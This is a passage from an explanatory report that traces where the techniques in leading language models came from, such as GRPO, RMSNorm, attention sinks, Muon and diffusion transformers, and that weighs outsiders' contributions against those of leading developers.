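This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, where $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens. If an answer has two tokens with ratios of 1.5 and 0.7, GRPO weights them very differently, while GSPO gives both a weight of 1.02. In a test on the 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO trained stably without reusing expert choices and learned faster than GRPO, which did reuse them. Alibaba then used GSPO for its latest Qwen3 models.

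Other experiments cast doubt on the team's explanation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio weighting from a GRPO-style algorithm and found almost no change in performance. Removing clipping as well made training collapse. Preliminary results suggested that GSPO may not need its ratio weighting either. If so, its benefit may come from clipping whole answers rather than single tokens.

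Cohere had found clipping unnecessary, but its training used answers from a nearly up-to-date policy. The later experiments deliberately used answers from older versions of the policy, so clipping probably matters more when the answers are out of date.

### What OpenAI already had

Mistral, NVIDIA and Alibaba have documented using GRPO or a close descendant, but none of them was a leading developer at the time. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appear not to have published any such document. OpenAI does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm it used even for gpt-oss.

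OpenAI did have the broader idea of using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length before it answers, and it released o1 several months before DeepSeek released R1. In January 2025 Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen had first-hand knowledge, and o1's existence supports his claim. But he didn't specify which ideas, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to stress that it had them first.

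DeepSeek published GRPO before OpenAI released o1, so it cannot have copied the algorithm from that model. Epoch AI credits OpenAI with the first reasoning model and DeepSeek with GRPO.

OpenAI's researchers already had most of the components of GRPO. The clipped objective came from their PPO paper, and DeepSeek credits the KL estimator to a 2020 piece by John Schulman, PPO's lead author. They could easily have replaced the value network with a group average, but they had less reason to than DeepSeek did, since they knew PPO well and had far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

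DeepSeek published GRPO, and no leading developer has documented using it, so the grades of evidence do not apply. OpenAI says it already had some of the core ideas behind R1, but no document shows whether OpenAI also used a group average as its baseline.

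## Where the parts of documented models came from

Outsiders published all six techniques described so far, so these examples cannot show how common outside techniques are in leading models. Tracing the origin of every component of a model gives a fairer count.

### The parts of gpt-oss

In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI cites a source for each main part of the architecture. The table lists eight of these parts and where the cited researchers were based.

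| Part | What it does | First publisher | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Uses only a few feed-forward networks for each token | Google | 2017 |
| Banded attention | Limits some layers to the most recent tokens | OpenAI | 2019 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers in a representation at a steady size | University of Edinburgh | 2019 |
| SwiGLU | Adds a gate to the feed-forward step | Google | 2020 |
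| Rotary position embeddings | Record the order of tokens | Zhuiyi Technology | 2021 |
| Grouped-query attention | Shares keys and values between heads | Google | 2023 |
| YaRN | Extends a rotary model to longer texts | Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva | 2023 |
| Learned softmax bias | Lets a head ignore every token | Evan Miller's blog, then MIT, Meta and others | 2023 |

Google published three of the eight, OpenAI one, and outsiders the other four. Google's three owe a great deal to Noam Shazeer, who was lead author of the papers on mixtures of experts and SwiGLU, and of the 2019 paper on multi-query attention, which grouped-query attention builds on.

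Banded attention is the sliding-window pattern that Raschka traced to the 2020 Longformer paper. OpenAI's card cites a 2019 paper by Rewon Child and colleagues at OpenAI.

RMSNorm and SwiGLU are both small changes to older parts. GPT-2 used layer normalization, which subtracts the average from a list of numbers and then divides by the standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

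$$x_i'=\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

The root mean square of the list (1, 7) is 5, so RMSNorm turns the list into (0.2, 1.4), while layer normalization turns it into (−1, 1). Raschka explains that RMSNorm takes less computation because it requires only one summary statistic of the list instead of two.

SwiGLU changes the feed-forward step by replacing its first matrix with two. The model multiplies the representation by each, passes one result through the non-linear function and multiplies it by the other, entry by entry, before the last matrix:

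$$W_2\left(\mathrm{swish}(Wx)\odot Vx\right),\qquad \mathrm{swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first factor acts as a gate. If an entry of $Wx$ is −5, the gate is −0.03 and blocks nearly all of the matching entry of $Vx$. If the entry of $Wx$ is 3, the gate is 2.86 and enlarges the matching entry.

### Letting a head attend to nothing

The learned softmax bias deals with a side effect of the attention formula. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head has to spread its full attention over the tokens it can see, even when none of them is relevant. In a 2023 blog post called *Attention Is Off By One*, Evan Miller described this as a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed", and proposed adding 1 to the denominator. OpenAI's version replaces the 1 with a number that each head learns. With $s_i$ for the attention scores and $b$ for the learned bias, the weights are

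$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Setting $b$ to 0 gives Miller's formula, because $e^0$ is 1.

Suppose an attention head scores three tokens at −3 each. Ordinary softmax gives each a third of the attention, as if all three mattered. Miller's formula gives them 13 per cent in total, and a bias of 2 reduces that to 2 per cent. If one token's score rises to 5, the total is 99 per cent with Miller's formula and 95 per cent with the bias of 2, so the head can still attend normally to a relevant token.

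Guangxuan Xiao, an MIT student who did part of the work as an intern at Meta, came to the same problem because he wanted chatbots to keep going in conversations of any length. The obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens in the key-value cache. When Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, using Llama 2 13B and a cache of 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity on a book was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40.

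Perplexity was still only 5.60 when the team replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, so the tokens' meaning did not matter. In most layers, the model had learned to put unneeded attention on the first few tokens, which every later token can attend to. The team called them attention sinks. Deleting them removes a large part of the softmax denominator, which inflates the weights on all the other tokens. Keeping them let several models process 4 million tokens without breaking down, though the models still could not use anything that had dropped out of the cache.

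Xiao and colleagues then trained three small models, each with 160 million parameters, to see whether a built-in sink would remove the need for those first tokens. One used ordinary softmax, one used Miller's formula, and one had a special learned token at the start of every training text. The table gives their perplexity with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
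|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| Miller's formula | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with the learned token needed only that token as a sink. With Miller's formula, the model still used early tokens as sinks, so a fixed 1 in the denominator was apparently not enough. OpenAI's bias lies between the two designs. Each head learns its own value, but that value is the same for every query, whereas a sink token's key lets it attract some queries more than others.

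In *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, MIT HAN Lab's account of the research, Xiao overstates the connection by writing that OpenAI explicitly attributes its design to this work. OpenAI writes only that the bias is "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", which would also be true if its engineers had come up with it themselves. They had a reason to, because the start of a long text cannot serve as a sink in a layer that attends to only the latest 128 tokens, and OpenAI had been using layers with limited windows since GPT-3. However, no document shows that OpenAI had a bias like this before 2023.

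The problem was older than either publication. MIT HAN Lab cites a 2019 study of BERT that found attention heads focusing heavily on punctuation and separator tokens, apparently as a way of doing nothing. Other developers have since chosen different remedies. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, a 2026 conference paper, compares OpenAI's bias with the gated attention in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

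### Public parts in a public model

Raschka found "nothing novel or unusual at first glance" in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and its smaller version closely resembles a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released three months earlier. OpenAI may have deliberately built gpt-oss from public parts and kept better ones for its main models, since releasing an open-weight model reveals its design. Or it may have had few architectural secrets to protect.

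OpenAI changed some of the published designs it used. Its softmax bias differs from both of the designs it cites, and in a footnote in the card it describes its version of SwiGLU as "unconventional", since it limits extreme values and adds a connection around the gate. These changes are minor, but OpenAI could easily have left them out if it had been determined to reveal nothing of its own.

The model's scores also suggest that OpenAI's closed models did not have a large hidden advantage in architecture. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1 per cent and o4-mini, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time, scored 81.4. On MMLU, they scored 90.0 and 93.0. However, a secret architecture might have made o4-mini much cheaper to run at the same quality. These scores would not reveal that, and OpenAI does not disclose o4-mini's size or training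 cost.

The card links gpt-oss to the main models through one outside technique, byte-pair encoding. OpenAI says that the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, uses this method and extends the tokenizer in GPT-4o and o4-mini. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, "th" becomes a token, and a later merge may produce "the". Rico Sennrich and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh introduced the method to machine translation in 2015, and Sennrich later co-wrote the RMSNorm paper. This is evidence of the first grade, because OpenAI is describing its main models, and it shows that they use at least one technique from a university.

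The objection therefore does more to weaken gpt-oss as evidence of what OpenAI lacks than as evidence of what it uses. A company would take a risk by using millions of processor-hours to train a model built from parts its engineers did not already know well.

### Thirty-six techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3, including those the companies carried over from earlier models. He selected techniques based on whether the developers used them rather than how often researchers cite them.

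He marks 7 of the 36 as academic. Apart from RMSNorm, byte-pair encoding and FlashAttention, they are:

- AdamW, a version of the Adam training procedure
- context parallelism, which splits a long text across processors
- warp specialization, which gives groups of threads on a chip different jobs
- the practice of ending pretraining on high-quality data

He marks the other 29 as industry, a label that covers both Google and Zhuiyi. He does not name the employers, but the cited papers list them. Sorting the entries by the authors' main employer is more informative.

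| Where the authors mainly worked | Entries |
|---|---|
| Google, DeepMind or OpenAI | 8 |
| Meta or DeepSeek, which built the two models | 11 |
| Microsoft or NVIDIA | 6 |
| Other companies | 4 |
| Universities | 7 |

Six of the eight items in the first row came from Google: the transformer, SwiGLU, grouped-query attention, Rabe and Staats's memory-saving attention, the SentencePiece tokenizer and the GPipe training system. The other two are DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws and an OpenAI method for training models to fill gaps in a text. The "other companies" are Zhuiyi, the British chip designer Graphcore, the software company ServiceNow and Singapore's Sea, none of them a leading developer of language models.

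Less than a quarter of the techniques in the catalogue came from companies that led the field at the time. Excluding the entries from Meta and DeepSeek raises the leading companies' share to only 8 of 25. Microsoft and NVIDIA mostly contributed ways to spread training over many processors, which universities could rarely test at full scale.

Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for V3, so the catalogue probably overstates China's contribution. Of the six entries marked as Chinese, only rotary position embeddings did not come from DeepSeek. The catalogue also lists papers rather than separate ideas, so training a model to predict several tokens at once appears twice, once for Meta's paper and once for DeepSeek's variant.

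The techniques listed for both models are less exposed to this bias, because neither company invented them. The five are the transformer, byte-pair encoding, rotary embeddings, AdamW and ZeRO, a Microsoft method that divides a training program's stored data among processors. Only the transformer came from a leading developer, and two of the others came from universities. The models probably share more techniques than these, since developers do not cite every standard part.

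The catalogue cannot include anything that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic developed and kept private. Barnett lists this as a limitation, and it is the most serious one for judging which techniques leading developers already have. He also left out post-training techniques, including LoRA, direct preference optimization and GRPO.

### Google's lead in an earlier count

An older study, *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), seems to show the opposite. It covers the ten language models trained with the most computation among those publicly documented in June 2023, including Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA, and counts how often these models used each of 26 innovations from companies.

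| Company | Innovations | Times adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 |

OpenAI's innovations appeared about a third as often as Google's. Google led because it had more innovations; on average, an innovation from either company appeared in about four of the ten models.

The study compared companies, so its published ranking leaves out techniques that only universities had worked on, such as the original Adam. It counted papers with both university and company authors toward the company. Cottier and colleagues name layer normalization as one of their two examples of Google innovations. It came from three researchers at the University of Toronto, one of whom, Geoffrey Hinton, also worked at Google.

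The counts also depend on how the innovations are divided into entries. The 2017 transformer paper alone accounts for three: the general architecture, the encoder-decoder version, and the sinusoidal position embeddings. Removing the entry for using examples in a prompt would put Meta ahead of OpenAI.

It can be hard to tell who published a technique first. Most models now normalize a representation before each attention or feed-forward step instead of afterwards. OpenAI cites its own GPT-2 paper and a 2020 study for this. Cottier and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Megatron paper credits GPT-2 and BERT, but the BERT paper does not explicitly mention the change, and the GPT-2 paper cites a paper on image recognition. They chose a 2019 paper by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli of Meta as the source. They warn that such choices are "somewhat arbitrary" and that readers should treat the results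 with particular caution.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Google was by far the most productive company up to 2023, but a ranking of companies cannot show how much came from universities. Barnett's catalogue includes universities and newer models, and Google's share is smaller there. Neither study covers GPT-4 or the models after it, because OpenAI had stopped publishing the necessary details. Cottier and colleagues also had to leave out GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2.

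### A few large gains and many small ones

Both counts give the transformer the same weight as a minor change to normalization. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure each change's contribution as a compute-equivalent gain. A new method that needs 50 units of computation to match a result that used to take 100 has a gain of 2.

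The MIT-led team started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an alternative. These are the gains they measured, along with where each newer method came from.

| Change | Gain | Origin of the newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each step instead of after | 1.87 | Meta, according to Cottier and colleagues |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 | Universities |
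| Rotary instead of sinusoidal positions | 1.44 | Zhuiyi Technology |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU, the function in GPT-2 | 1.17 | Google |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 | University of Edinburgh |

Among these smaller improvements, those from outsiders did at least as well as Google's, but the gains do not simply multiply. Results from reverting the position encoding, normalization, feed-forward function and learning-rate schedule separately implied that reverting all four would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55. When the team reverted them together, the measured factor was only 1.33. The parts of a modern model work well together, so putting a single old part into one does more harm than that part did in an old model.

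The transformer itself brought a far larger gain in efficiency. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads a text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's lead grew with scale. Each tenfold increase in computation cut the transformer's loss by about 19 per cent and the LSTM's by about 14 per cent, not counting the loss that no model can remove. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly poor level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better level.

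Extending these curves to a typical large training run of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| The transformer | 352 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Everything else in the estimate, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 |

Because the factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the progress. Adding Chinchilla scaling brings the share to 88 per cent. The four smaller changes, with a combined factor of 1.33, account for less than 4 per cent.

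Google published the transformer, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. Weighted by importance, then, most of this progress came from leading developers, though outsiders contributed many of the parts. The Chinchilla gain came partly from correcting a mistake by OpenAI, whose earlier rule had put too much of the computation into model size. The transformer drew on outside work on attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced for translation in 2014 while working mostly at the University of Montreal.

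A technique whose benefit grows with scale can look ordinary in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this makes the most valuable ideas hard to recognise without a lot of computation, which would favour large companies even if small groups had equally good ideas.

The exact percentages are unreliable because the transformers in the scaling tests had at most 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "heroically extrapolating". When the team changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, holding the measured results at the low end fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling still accounted for most of the total in each case.

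The measure also misses much of what the six techniques in the earlier sections do. It covers only one of them, rotary embeddings. The team tested those on texts of 128 tokens, but position encoding probably matters more in longer texts. FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations, so its gain on this measure would be 1. Multi-head latent attention helps mainly when a model generates text, and the other three techniques belong to post-training.

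Training data could matter more than any of these changes except the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite research in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, and the creators of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. Epoch AI argues that better data explains much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, compares the change in model design from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2 with the change in public datasets between 2019 and 2025. On a reading the piece calls naive, most of the progress up to 2024 came from the data.

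The origins of those gains are much harder to trace than the origins of an architecture. Only four of Barnett's 36 entries concern data or tokenization. OpenAI says little about gpt-oss's training text except that it focuses on science, coding and general knowledge and was filtered to remove harmful material.

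## How outside techniques reach leading developers, and why those developers had not found them

Outside techniques tend to reach large models by a similar route. A small team gets a good result on a cheap test and releases its code. Open projects reproduce the result, a better-funded company tries the idea on a bigger model, and eventually someone risks it in a training run that costs millions of dollars. Rotary embeddings went from Su's blog to EleutherAI's tests and then to Google's PaLM in about a year. Each step is better documented for Muon, a newer technique for training models.

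### Muon, from a speed contest to trillion-parameter models

Muon is an optimizer, the part of a training program that calculates how to change the parameters. After each batch of text, the program computes a gradient, which gives the direction each parameter should move to reduce the loss, and the optimizer uses it to calculate the changes. Adam and its variant AdamW have been the usual optimizers for about ten years. They treat a matrix of parameters as a long list of separate numbers and scale the change to each one by the typical size of its recent gradients.

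According to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), Muon came out of a contest to train nanoGPT as fast as possible. NanoGPT is a small copy of GPT-2 whose code OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy had released. The record was 45 minutes in May 2024. That October, Keller Jordan and several collaborators lowered it with Muon, an optimizer that treats each matrix as a whole.

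Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients, $M$. Like any matrix, $M$ has a decomposition $USV^{\top}$, in which $U$ and $V$ contain a set of directions and the diagonal matrix $S$ contains the strength of each. Muon sets every strength to 1:

$$M=USV^{\top}\ \longrightarrow\ UV^{\top}$$

Suppose that

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}5.05&4.95\\4.95&5.05\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix combines one direction of strength 10 with another of strength 0.1. Adam, in simplified form, would scale all four entries to about 1, which removes the weak direction. Muon turns $M$ into a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so both directions have strength 1. This is meant to help because weak directions may carry rare but useful information.

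Computing the decomposition exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead divides $M$ by its overall size, so that no strength is above 1, and then applies this formula five times:

$$X'=aX+b\,(XX^{\top})X+c\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

Each round changes a strength $s$ to $as+bs^3+cs^5$ and keeps the directions the same. Jordan's team chose 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315 for $a$, $b$ and $c$. In the example, the strengths start at 1 and 0.01, and after five rounds both are about 0.70. They don't reach 1, but training works as long as they are roughly equal.

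The extra arithmetic is small. For a square matrix with $m$ rows, the five rounds take about $30m^3$ operations, while training that matrix on a batch of $B$ tokens takes $6m^2B$. The ratio is $5m/B$, which would be 0.5 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model, with 16,384 rows and batches of 16 million tokens.

In the nanoGPT contest, training was 35 per cent faster with Muon than with AdamW, according to PyTorch. With Muon, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the level of the largest GPT-2 in ten hours on eight H100s, about 25 per cent less time than with AdamW. Jordan's team also released its code. Replacing AdamW with Muon takes only a few lines, and Jordan writes in *Muon optimizer* that users should need to retune only the learning rate.

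Other contestants then tested Muon by trying to beat it. Muon takes slightly longer per step than AdamW, so anyone who could make AdamW learn as much from the same text would have set a record by switching back. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon. By August 2026 the record was 1.23 minutes.

The contest models had only 124 million parameters, so it was unclear whether Muon would work at the sizes companies cared about. Moonshot AI used Muon to train Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight has 16 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and adjusted the size of the updates.

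The updates needed adjusting because their entries shrink as the matrix grows. When all the strengths are 1, the squared entries of an $m$ by $n$ matrix add up to the smaller of $m$ and $n$, so a typical entry has a size of $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$. That is 0.031 for a square matrix with 1,024 rows and 0.008 for one with 16,384. Without a correction, the parameters in large matrices would change more slowly than those in small ones. Contestants who all train the same small model could easily miss this.

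According to NVIDIA, Moonshot later trained Kimi K2 with Muon, and Z.ai used it for GLM-5. DeepSeek used it for a 2026 model, and *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) notes that Microsoft used it for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. NVIDIA's Megatron and the DeepSpeed library now support Muon, so other developers can try it without writing their own version.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have documented using Muon. Noah Amsel of New York University, who helped to improve Muon, told the Simons Foundation that some "frontier-scale" models use one of its components, but the foundation did not name them in its account. Jordan now works at OpenAI, which suggests the company is interested in optimizers like Muon but doesn't show that it trains its models with one.

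### What makes a technique easy to take up

A developer about to start an expensive training run needs to know that a new technique won't damage the model. This was easy to establish for FlashAttention because it is exact, meaning it computes the same function as standard attention. Dao had previously spent a few years on approximate methods. In a 2023 podcast interview about *FlashAttention-2*, he recalled that people who trained large models told him they tended not to use such methods, which often lowered quality without saving time.

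Exact techniques also take little compute to check, because a developer can run the old and new versions for a few steps and compare the results. In Barnett's catalogue, 13 of the 36 pretraining techniques are mathematically equivalent to what they replace. For eight of those 13, the original experiments took a negligible number of operations, though often on a lot of hardware.

Rotary embeddings and Muon change the trained model, but a developer can first compare them with the methods they replace on small models. Multi-head latent attention is harder to adopt because a developer normally has to choose it before pretraining and write new kernels for it, and the main benefit comes only when the finished model generates text. This may be partly why no leading developer has documented using it.

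Good code also makes a technique easier to adopt. While writing the first FlashAttention paper, Dao told an adviser by email that the code would matter most, and the team put much of its effort into making the code fast and usable. He did not expect it to become so popular.

Dao also described a feedback loop that favours techniques that fit into a transformer. Engineers have spent years making transformers run well on NVIDIA's chips, and chipmakers design for the models people use. A very different design can therefore run slowly even if it would be better given the same engineering effort.

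Developers sometimes choose convenience over a measured improvement. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that tokenizers trained in-house somewhat improved the model, but the team used OpenAI's published tokenizer because it worked with Microsoft's existing tools. Keeping to standard attention components also let the team use FlashAttention-4, which had come out only months earlier.

### Hiring the inventor

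A developer can also hire the people who invented a technique. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, uses a design that one of the project's leaders published before joining the company.

That design is the diffusion transformer, which Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, introduced for generating images. A diffusion model learns by removing noise. During training, the program mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

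$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

If $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.64, the result is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. A network estimates the noise from the mixture alone. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time.

In nearly all earlier diffusion models, this network was a U-Net, which processes an image mostly by combining neighbouring points. William Peebles, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Saining Xie of New York University replaced it with a standard transformer. A separate network first compresses a 256 by 256 image to a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each point. The transformer cuts the grid into square patches and treats each as a token, so patches two points wide give 256 tokens and patches four points wide give 64.

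The pair trained 12 models of different sizes and patch widths, and found that models using more computation per image generally produced better images. Smaller patches helped even though they barely changed the number of parameters. The best model set a record on a standard test of image quality. The researchers took nearly all their training settings from an OpenAI U-Net called ADM and did not tune the learning rate, so the transformer's advantage is unlikely to come from favourable settings.

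OpenAI was already close to this idea. Its researchers had studied how U-Nets scale. Its image generator DALL·E 2 used a transformer in a diffusion process, but only to produce a compact summary of the image. OpenAI does not appear to have published an image generator in which a transformer replaced the U-Net.

Tim Brooks was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley in December 2022, when the paper came out, and joined OpenAI soon afterwards. Innovators Under 35's *Tim Brooks* (2025) describes how he and Peebles, a former Berkeley colleague, began building the video model together. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) states that Sora is a diffusion transformer and cites the paper by Peebles and Xie. Sora's patches extend over time as well as space. OpenAI found that samples improved markedly with more training computation, but it published no comparison with a U-Net, so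 outsiders can't tell how much of Sora's quality came from the transformer.

OpenAI's description of its own main video model is clear evidence that it adopted the diffusion transformer. But the technique was only partly a university invention. Peebles did the work during an internship at Meta, and the largest model was trained on a 256-core cluster of Google's TPUs, which few students could otherwise have used.

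A new employee brings knowledge that papers usually leave out, such as which variations failed. Brooks later moved to Google DeepMind, and Peebles left OpenAI in April 2026, weeks after the company announced the end of Sora, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reports. Knowledge that moves with people leaves few documents. Hiring can also end a line of public research. If Jordan finds a better optimizer at OpenAI, the company may never publish it.

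Leading companies can afford to hire this way. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

### Why outsiders found them first

Many outside techniques took little computing power to discover. Barnett estimated the computing resources used in the original experiments for 36 techniques to find out whether limits on computing power would slow AI research. About half would have needed no more than eight H100s, which fit in a single server. The table converts some of his hardware figures into H100s.

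| Technique | Operations | Hardware (equivalent number of H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Context parallelism | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400 |

These estimates leave out failed experiments and the later work of showing that a technique still helps in a large model. Among experiments that took a significant amount of computation, that amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Barnett calculates that if the trends continue, the median in 2028 will be 10²⁴ operations and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s, which few universities could afford.

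Low costs explain how outsiders could find these techniques, but a leading developer could have run the same experiments. One reason outsiders often found them first is that there are many more outsiders. As an invented example, suppose 50 outside groups each have a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular technique this year, and one company has a 10 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one outside group will find it, even though the company is five times as likely to find it as any single group.

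Outsiders also choose different projects. In the same interview, Dao, guessing roughly, suggested that companies want projects with perhaps a 70 per cent chance of working because they have quarterly goals to meet. Doctoral students can each try a different, stranger idea with perhaps a 30 per cent chance, and they count an interesting finding as success. Dao was about to become a professor at Princeton and called his view of academia biased. He also thought companies were better at making ideas work at scale.

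Some discoveries depended on knowledge from other fields. FlashAttention used methods that computer scientists had developed by the 1980s for sorting data too big for a computer's fast memory. Dao's group at Stanford included people who worked on theory, computer systems and applications, and he credits the discovery to the exchange between them. Muon later benefited from a similar mix of expertise. Its inventors had used a single, good enough set of coefficients for every round of its formula. David Persson, a specialist in numerical linear algebra, worked with Amsel and Robert Gower of the Flatiron Institute to find the best possible coefficients for each round.

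Google had nearly all the mathematics for Muon years earlier. In 2018 its researchers published Shampoo, an optimizer that multiplies each gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. If Shampoo uses only the current gradient, $G=USV^{\top}$, its update becomes

$$(GG^{\top})^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^{\top}G)^{-1/4}=UV^{\top}$$

Without the running average, Muon's update is one that Shampoo computes with inverse fourth roots, which are slow and need high precision. Muon's inventors found a faster way to compute nearly the same update, and the contest gave them a reason to save every second.

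Having little computing power pushes companies to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A leading developer may prefer a proven method, because a failed training run costs it many times more.

Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that companies with less compute probably innovate more slowly. Leading developers can test more ideas and check whether they work at scale. Even MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computation for experiments than for final training runs. Leading developers also probably have the best researchers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances, including modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

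The transformer doesn't fit part of Epoch AI's argument well. Its inventors used eight P100 processors with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, so a university could have run the experiments. Google's advantage at that point was probably its researchers, while its computing power mattered more in showing how much the design gained from scale. Scaling laws and reasoning models fit the argument better, because large experiments were central to both.

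### Why developers ignore most published changes

Leading developers have good reason to be sceptical of outside papers. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the transformer in the same codebase. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped, such as RMSNorm and SwiGLU, were mostly either small changes or ones that researchers had developed in that codebase. Many of the original gains had apparently depended on details of each team's code.

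New optimizers have an especially poor record. Michael Crawshaw, a researcher who is joining the Flatiron Institute, describes the many attempts to replace Adam as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". The usual problem is that researchers tune their own method carefully and AdamW hardly at all. Jordan, as quoted by varunneal, dismisses papers on new optimizers and says, "I only trust speedruns." In a speedrun, a new method has to beat the previous record, which competitors have already tuned as well as they can.

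*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) reports a fairer comparison from Stanford, covering ten optimizers at four model sizes with careful tuning for each. Earlier papers had claimed their methods were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In the Stanford tests, the best optimizers, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Comparing optimizers partway through training could also mislead, because their ranking sometimes changed as the learning rate fell.

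Several companies chose Muon for models of around a trillion parameters, a size at which it would be useless if that decline continued. Their own tests presumably showed a worthwhile gain. Muon also saves memory, since it stores one running average for each parameter, while AdamW stores two.

Not every gain shrinks as models get larger. *Tune the Baseline First* examines a variant of Muon that changes the weight decay during training. When ordinary Muon was tuned just as carefully, the variant kept about 10 per cent of its advantage in the smallest models, 13 per cent in the next size up and 21 per cent in the largest. But the largest models used only 15 million parameters per token, so the result is weak evidence about commercial models.

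Developers therefore run their own tests. Microsoft AI found that the benefits of new ideas often shrink as computation increases, so it tests each proposed change on a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size. The team first fits a curve to the loss $L$ that its current design reaches with computation $C$:

$$L=AC^{-\alpha}+E$$

It then calculates the new design's compute-equivalent gain, the measure that Gundlach and colleagues used, which Microsoft calls an efficiency gain:

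$$\text{efficiency gain}=\frac{1}{C_{\text{new}}}\left(\frac{A}{L_{\text{new}}-E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

One proposal was to put a mixture of experts, including one shared expert, in every layer instead of every second layer. Its efficiency gain, where a value above 1 favours the change, was 1.03 measured in operations but 0.82 measured in training time, and Microsoft kept its existing layout. A paper that counted only operations would have made the rejected design look better.

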